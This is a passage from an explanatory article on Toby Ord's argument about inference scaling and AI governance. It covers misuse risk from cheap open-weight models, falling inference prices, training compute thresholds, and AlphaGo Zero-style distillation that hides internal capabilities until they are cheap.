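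The security results count against part of this argument. 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. At those prices, the cost of inference does little to prevent people from misusing a capable open model. Ord accepts that misuse is an exception, because someone who needs only a few dangerous answers can pay a high price for each. Spending more on inference could even increase this risk by letting weaker models reach a dangerous level of capability.

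A more general objection is that prices fall, so expensive inference only delays the spread of a capability. Even a 10,000-fold extra cost would disappear in 5.7 years if prices fell fivefold a year. Ord's own claims have also become more cautious. The summary of the February 2025 version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), stated that heavy use of inference would lower the importance of open-weight models and of securing closed ones, while the October version says "somewhat lower".

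Training thresholds also remain useful because large models can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still exceed the thresholds. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold for models trained to make heavy use of inference, or judging models by what they can do with a large budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

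Developers may also use the extra inference during training instead of selling it to customers. Ord's example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which used a slow search through possible moves to improve its play during training. The developers then trained the program to choose similar moves without the search, and repeated the process many times. The final version had a rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, which is still professional level. If the same method works for language models, a company could pay for the expensive stages privately and release a model that is cheap to run. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their internal systems can do. Otherwise the public might first see a capability when it is already cheap, without the warning period that expensive inference would have provided.
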